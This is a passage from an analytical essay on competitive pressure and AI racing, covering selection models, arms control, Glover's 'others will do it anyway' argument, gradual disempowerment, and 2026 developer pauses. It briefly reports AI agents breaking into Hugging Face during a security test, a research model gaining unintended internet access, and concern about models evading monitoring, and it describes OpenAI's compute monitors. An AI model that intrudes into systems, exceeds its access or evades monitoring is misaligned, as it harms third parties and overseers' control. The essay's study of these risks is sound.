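Competition can also be too weak to force a change. Many firms survive for years with much less productive methods than their rivals, as the Indian cotton mills did. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their experiment, a player using strategy B copies strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

Here e is the constant of about 2.718, f_A and f_B are the strategies' payoffs, and β (beta) is the strength of selection. If A earns 50 points more than B and β is 2, the player is practically certain to copy A. If β is 0.01, the value that best fitted the participants' behavior, the probability is only 62%.

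Regulation, by contrast, can preserve competition while removing the advantage of a dangerous method. After Congress required stronger steamboat boilers in 1852, an owner who paid for thicker walls no longer lost business to one who didn't. A national rule does not bind foreign rivals, so governments often fear that strict rules will leave their country behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the choice between security and regulation a false one, arguing from the history of nuclear power and biotechnology that rules help a country keep its technological lead. If that is right, other countries will eventually have a selfish reason to copy good rules. But a government that expects to lose the race within two years may be unwilling to wait for the benefits.

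Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit a technology that each would have kept building alone. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, which was easier because the two held so much of the world's power. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and they scrapped or canceled dozens of ships. They then competed in building cruisers, much as Ellul would have expected, until Britain, the United States and Japan limited those too in 1930. Japan withdrew from the system at the end of 1936.

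Such agreements depend heavily on whether governments can detect cheating. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers can watch. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons program after signing it.

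## The argument that others will do it anyway

People who doubt that rivals would keep an agreement often argue that if they don't build something dangerous, others will. If they are right, their own decision changes very little, which is close to what Ellul believed. The argument's two premises are that somebody else will build it anyway and that the outcome will then be no better, or even worse.

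The claim that others will do it anyway is a prediction, which justifies nothing by itself. A chemist who excuses his work on nerve gas by saying that another chemist would otherwise take the job also needs the premise that his refusal would not improve the outcome. The physicists who wanted an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one claimed a duty, so they needed the stronger premise that the outcome would be worse if Germany got the bomb first.

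### Putting numbers on the premises

The claim that "someone else will" is too vague to check unless the speaker says who would do it, when, how well and at what cost. Independent invention is common for problems that many people already want to solve, but much rarer for others. Going ahead can also make it easier for others to do the same. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built an atomic bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal.

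Suppose a company's project would cause 100 units of harm, and there is a 90% chance that another company will do the same thing if the first one abstains. Abstaining leaves an expected harm of 90, so it averts 10. If the units are deaths, that is ten lives. In general, abstaining averts

H − pR

where H is the harm if the company goes ahead, p is the chance that another does so if it abstains, and R is the harm in that case. Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above.

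| Assumption added | H | p | R | Harm averted by abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company may do the same thing at the same time | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| The other company would start two years later | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 19 |
| The other company would be less careful | 100 | 0.9 | 117 | −5.3 |
| The first company's entry would make its rivals hurry | 115 | 0.9 | 117 | 9.7 |

In this example, the harm is 5 units a year for twenty years, until a remedy is ready, so a two-year delay avoids 10 units. If the other company would cause 30% more harm each year, abstaining makes matters worse, and the first company can claim a duty to go ahead. But if the first company's entry would push rivals to rush out their own versions, adding 15 units of harm, it should abstain.

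The table leaves out what the company would lose by abstaining. If that loss were equivalent to 15, the company might refuse to abstain even though abstaining would avert harm of 9.7. But it would then be weighing its own loss against harm to other people, and couldn't say that abstaining would achieve nothing.

The 90% chance that someone else goes ahead may also depend on what the company does. If ten others each have an independent 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they took the first company's refusal as a sign that the project is unwise, and each one's chance fell to 5%, the combined chance would be 40%. Abstaining would then avert 60% of the expected harm, assuming the harm is the same whoever goes ahead.

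### Glover on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job working on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could say the same. Still, Glover thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he did.

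Glover distinguished making no difference from making a very small one. An election has an absolute threshold, so a single vote can have no effect on who wins. Some harms, however, are a matter of degree. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice.

To show that such tiny harms count, Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go as hungry as they did the first time. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

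This answers an engineer who contributes a small part to a harmful project, but not the weapons scientist, because someone else would do the scientist's share if he refused. Derek Parfit proposed another account of shared responsibility in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter changed whether he died, yet together they killed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, two companies can't both escape blame by saying that the other would have caused the harm anyway. But the view doesn't show how a company that can't influence its rival could reduce the harm.

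Glover did not think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Once the scientist's act is fully described, including the fact that an equally qualified person would replace him, that question has the same answer as asking what difference his own act makes. Glover also gave little weight to fairness when shirking burdens nobody. Someone who stops pushing a car makes the others push harder, but someone who stays home on election day doesn't make it harder for others to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that people who care about fairness may consider it wrong to leave the work to others even if doing so doesn't add to the others' burden.

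Glover gave more weight to side effects, through which one person's choice can make a difference even if someone else does the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research that his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may also make colleagues less willing to do such work, but only if they learn his reasons, and Rotblat's colleagues could not. Some effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too.

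Another reply appeals to integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought the traveler should consider that he would be doing the killing, as well as the number of deaths. Glover objected that a traveler who refuses puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. Glover accepted the excuse that others will do it anyway when side effects were not enough to defeat it, though he thought it was sometimes better not to say so publicly.

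Glover's objection is strong in this example because the traveler knows exactly what the soldiers will do. A government or company can usually only guess what its rivals will do, and it often has an interest in guessing that they will go ahead.

### The missile gap

A prediction about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments each build a weapon only because they expect the other to. Both predictions are then correct. An observer who sees both programs may conclude that restraint was never possible, but to test that conclusion he would need evidence of what each government would have done if it had expected the other to hold back.

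American fears about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s began with a false prediction in August 1958, when intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, wrote in a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Soviets had exactly four in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, but officials sidelined their views.

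After the American buildup, the Soviet Union expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so American missiles may not have been the main cause. But someone who looked only at the totals in 1970 could easily think that the analysts of 1958 had been right, but a few years early.

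An incorrect prediction can still be reasonable when people make it. In the Bulletin's view, the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb in 1942 were right to do so, given how little they knew about the German program. In the missile case, better information was available within a few years, because satellites could photograph launch sites. AI is harder to observe. The Bulletin reports AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that a country could easily fake progress in AI, and others might then spend heavily trying to match abilities that don't exist.

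### Talk of an AI race

Talk of a race can have effects whether or not anyone is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a limited number of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the field.

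Ó hÉigeartaigh later became more critical. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. He thought almost all the people promoting its stronger versions were Westerners, many of whom stood to gain from investment or looser rules. In his view, the real race to build human-level AI was between companies, most of them American.

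American opponents of regulation have often used the story of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk was Chinese global dominance. Even if China is racing, this argument also depends on the proposed rules slowing American companies enough to matter.

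People can profit from a true claim, and some who profit from this one evidently believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes journalists who reported that President Biden's senior officials constantly brought up China in background conversations about AI. This suggests the officials were sincere, though talking to journalists off the record is also a way to persuade the public.

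### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for a race before criticizing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. Supporters of racing assume that developers can build it soon and that the first country to control it will be able to dominate all the others. An authoritarian government might use that power to make its rule permanent. If such a government is racing or probably will, a democracy that holds back may lose its freedom for good.

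Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so it is better to have it sooner. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their research. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, and that a country only just ahead would find this much harder. People who think AGI is very dangerous can therefore still believe they have a duty to race.

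The premise that somebody will eventually build it also has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of these projects could succeed, the least cautious might determine the outcome for everyone.

### Objections and replies

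Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is dangerous even for the winner. Making AI act as its designers intend would not stop someone from misusing it, or a frightened rival from starting a war. Laws and treaties take time to negotiate however capable AI becomes. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A test for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

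They also doubt that coming first would bring lasting power, because a rival slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. The table gives one country's payoffs in the two-country example they use to illustrate their argument.

| Outcome for the country | Case for racing | A mutual race is more dangerous | Racing alone gains less | Joint restraint gains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
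| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy when racing alone gains only 3. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. It has a reason to hold back only in the last column. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 5q for restraint and 3q + (1 − q) for racing, so restraint is better when q is above one-third.

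Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If holding back alone is worth −6 instead of 0, because foreign domination would be so terrible, q has to be above about 78%. But if a mutual race is even worse than domination, a country should hold back even when its rival races. So two people who agree about the technology and about China can still disagree about racing, because one fears domination more and the other fears human extinction more.

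The chance q also depends on what the country itself does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and note that the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to allow such sales.

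Supporters of racing can reply that China may be hiding its program or may start one later, and that by the time the evidence is clear, it could be too late to catch up. They can also point out that the chip sales are evidence about American policy, not Chinese intentions. This reply is fair, but it is a clearer reason to gather intelligence and prepare a response than to race now. If Chinese leaders are undecided, an American race could persuade them to race too.

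Rendall and colleagues also question whether a lead would improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States succeeds, and if the American government then chooses to slow down. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. Supporters could partly answer these objections by committing in advance to conditions under which they would stop. Without such a commitment, the United States may use up its lead by racing further, and the claim that it would be the more careful developer becomes harder to believe.

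Restraint has practical problems too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor agreements with inspections and penalties. They also consider having countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but admit this could lead to war. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers do without huge data centers, which are the easiest thing to monitor or attack. Supporters of racing can therefore argue that restraint would only postpone the problem, though a delay is valuable if people use it to make AI safer.

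A country can also share safety research without waiting for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to trust Soviet leaders to benefit, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, if others are going to build superintelligence anyway, every country has a reason to help them keep control of it.

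## Competitive pressure to build and deploy AI

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, most people could lose their influence over companies and governments that no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could cause this without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power. How likely this is depends on how much competitive pressure there is on the companies that develop AI, the organizations that adopt it and the states that want it.

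### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and spending. Labor has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so firms mostly pay people to make things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders.

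Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may eventually do nearly all intellectual work, including the work people would otherwise move to. A company that insists on human oversight will then be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and will have to give up the oversight or lose business. Companies also have other incentives to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and governments tax and regulate human labor more heavily than AI. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, so employers have fewer people to hire instead.

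Institutions that can do without people have less reason to look after them. Workers who lose their wages also lose their power as consumers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can ignore most of its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Remedies can move the problem elsewhere, as when the state pays everyone an income and people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome people are rich but have little say, and in the worst they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

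Ellul made much the same argument about Lenin's political technique, which rivals had to copy or lose to. But Kulveit and colleagues name incentives that governments could change, for instance by taxing AI as heavily as labor. They also propose four kinds of remedy: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems acquire, strengthening human control of institutions, and finding ways to keep whole institutions serving people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They also think better of the present than Ellul, who believed that modern institutions had already turned people into recording devices. In their view, people's work inside institutions does much to keep those institutions tolerable.

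The argument holds only if organizations fall behind their competitors when they keep people in the process, which will be true of some and not others. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company, and each mistake does $500 of damage. Employees can check every decision for $8 per decision and catch 90% of the mistakes.

| Error rate | Share of damage the company pays | Daily cost without checks | Daily cost with checks |
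|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 1% | 100% | $5,000 | $8,500 |
| 2% | 50% | $5,000 | $8,500 |

A company that pays for all the damage will keep its checkers until the error rate falls below about 1.8%. Below that rate, a rival without checkers has lower costs, even if every manager in the industry would prefer to keep people involved. In the last row, customers bear half the damage, so the company drops the checks even though they would prevent $9,000 of damage for $8,000. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would reverse the decision.

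### Signs of pressure on developers

AI companies are moving fast. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025.

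Models are also improving faster. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its errors on text it hasn't seen are measured by the pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Speed alone is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because a company without rivals might also spend heavily on a product customers want, and better research tools could explain some of the faster progress. Long-term contracts are stronger evidence. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, puts commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, each about eleven times the company's current annual revenue. Even if these figures are only roughly right, neither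 company could easily afford a long pause. But their executives chose to sign the contracts, and so created some of the pressure they now face.

Those executives also describe the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd once one grasps how much is at stake. Both executives describe a course they would prefer and say that rivalry makes it harder to follow, so they seem to be doing more than registering which method is best.

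### What slowing down cost

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, could be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

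The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely serious violation and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the work.

Anthropic did not join in, and said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused alone again, from September 20 to October 1. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to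 the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

In the simplest model of a race, neither company should slow down alone, but OpenAI did so twice. Its executives may have judged that an accident would hurt the company more than a short delay, which would make caution the better choice even for a selfish company. These were real decisions made under pressure, but the pauses lasted only 25 days altogether and covered different kinds of work. OpenAI has not published how much money or how many customers it lost by pausing, so outsiders can't tell how much it was willing to give up.

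Ellul would have pointed out, correctly, that training resumed and that OpenAI spent much of the pause building more technique, such as stronger isolation and automated monitors. But people at OpenAI chose to build the monitors before resuming, when they could have resumed without them.

The Chinese company Moonshot permanently gave up some performance when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot sacrificed about a sixth of the possible gain. This is a small counterexample to automatism, because the company had measured the stronger version and released the weaker one. The model still ranked first on a general index among those whose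 weights anyone can download, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. But most customers don't buy a model for its hacking skills, so this was a mild test of Moonshot's restraint. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

### Competing to be careful

Amodei thinks competition can also spread caution, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits did this, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

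The mechanism is ordinary competitive selection, except that companies are competing for scarce employees, some of whom care about safety. It could work for inexpensive practices that recruits can see, but it is less likely to work for a delay that costs billions, because investors and customers also choose between companies. The evidence is also Amodei's own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that the story may mislead rival companies in some cases, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, and rivals may therefore overestimate how much recruits care.

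Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it pushes others to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei accepts that there is a tension. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

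Amodei also calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Calling it infeasible is close to Ellul's view, but calling it undesirable is a judgment about AI's benefits and about authoritarian states developing it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he thinks a company can stop even if the whole field can't.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects inevitability altogether. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money. He also doubts that Anthropic should help set the pace when it is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader does gain if everyone slows down while it is ahead. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but the case for slowing down could still be right.

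### A shared limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, a company that respects the limits still has to trust its competitors to do the same.

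Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they show competitors where it stands. It published them anyway, accepting another disadvantage. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, though, companies are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities, so such openness could backfire if no agreement follows.

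Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127 on a combined measure of general capability because it had learned much more from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

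Kaplan also objects that companies could react by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, a stage he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

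Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also found that companies could game a limit on perplexity. For example, a very capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would look safe. They still thought the limit would do some good, though less than other proposals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work of developing new models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

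Pachocki and Kaplan are openly arguing about which measure to use. The choice would determine which company or method had to stop first. Once developers agreed on a measure and a threshold, anyone could tell which models were over the limit. Developers would therefore make the decision when they set the standard, as with the thickness of steamboat boilers.

### Why organizations adopt AI

A manager may adopt AI because measurements show that it works better, or because rivals are using it and she is afraid to wait. Only the first reason fits Ellul's automatism, but executives often admit to the second. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. About 65% said that they chose uses of AI based on return on investment, so at least 29% gave both answers. The chief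 executives reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services and gains from executives' fear of falling behind, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often the projects disappoint.

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge whether it helps them. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. AI has become far better at programming since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The mistaken belief matters more here, because people can't automatically choose the better method if even its users can't tell which method is better.

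More recent studies find large gains in output, but the size depends on what they count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The developers had about as much choice as Taylor's laborers, but management had set their target before anyone could measure the result. A target measured in code changes also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes. And if each developer's output doubles while the share of reversals stays the same, colleagues have twice as many changes to review and the firm reverses twice as many.

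Demirer, Musolff and Yang also measured later stages of the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. AI would look like a huge success to a manager who counted coding activity and a useful improvement to one who counted releases, but a manager who counted downloads might see little reason to pay for it. The additional code that never reached a user made nobody's product more attractive, so it fits neither automatism nor a shrewd response to competition.

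Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organizations will largely determine how fast it affects society. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The gap between coding and releases fits this view. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the work and persuade customers to use it, and a company can't speed up those steps just by generating more code.

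Their view disagrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* more about timing than direction. Slow adoption doesn't remove the incentives, but it gives legislators and voters time to change them. Kulveit and colleagues also describe pressures that don't depend on AI being better. If most of a person's colleagues and friends communicate through AI systems, refusing to use one becomes difficult, much as a farmer can't easily give up spraying when pesticide drifts over from neighboring fields. Some people would then adopt a method they like less because many others already use it, not because it is more efficient.

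### States as rivals and customers

States have the most obvious reason to fear a rival's AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* lists competition between states among the main incentives for governments to hand work over to machines. American policy in 2026 mostly favored speed. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having the companies police themselves.

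But governments acted as though they could still control the race. Amodei reports that the White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that the accord encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI says it will argue for international standards on when development should slow down or stop. None of this is binding yet, but it shows that rival governments can cooperate on accidents while they compete for the lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons security.

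The clearest conflict over limits was between the American government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems.

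The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

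Automatism can't explain this dispute. The Pentagon was willing to give up one of the most capable models so that no supplier could restrict how it used AI, and Anthropic was willing to lose a powerful customer. They disagreed about who should control the technology, as General Electric and its machinists had over record-playback, and no measurement of Claude's performance could have settled that. Rivalry with other states may partly explain why the Pentagon wanted no restrictions, but not why the government punished Anthropic when it could have bought from another supplier.

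The dispute also bears on the argument that states are safer when they depend on people. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will remove this check. A supplier's conditions could replace a small part of that check, but the appeals court's majority treated the supplier's influence as the danger. The government has a fair point, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide how the country defends itself. If another company accepts the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal will mainly change who gets the contract. If Congress set the same conditions by law, they would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself.
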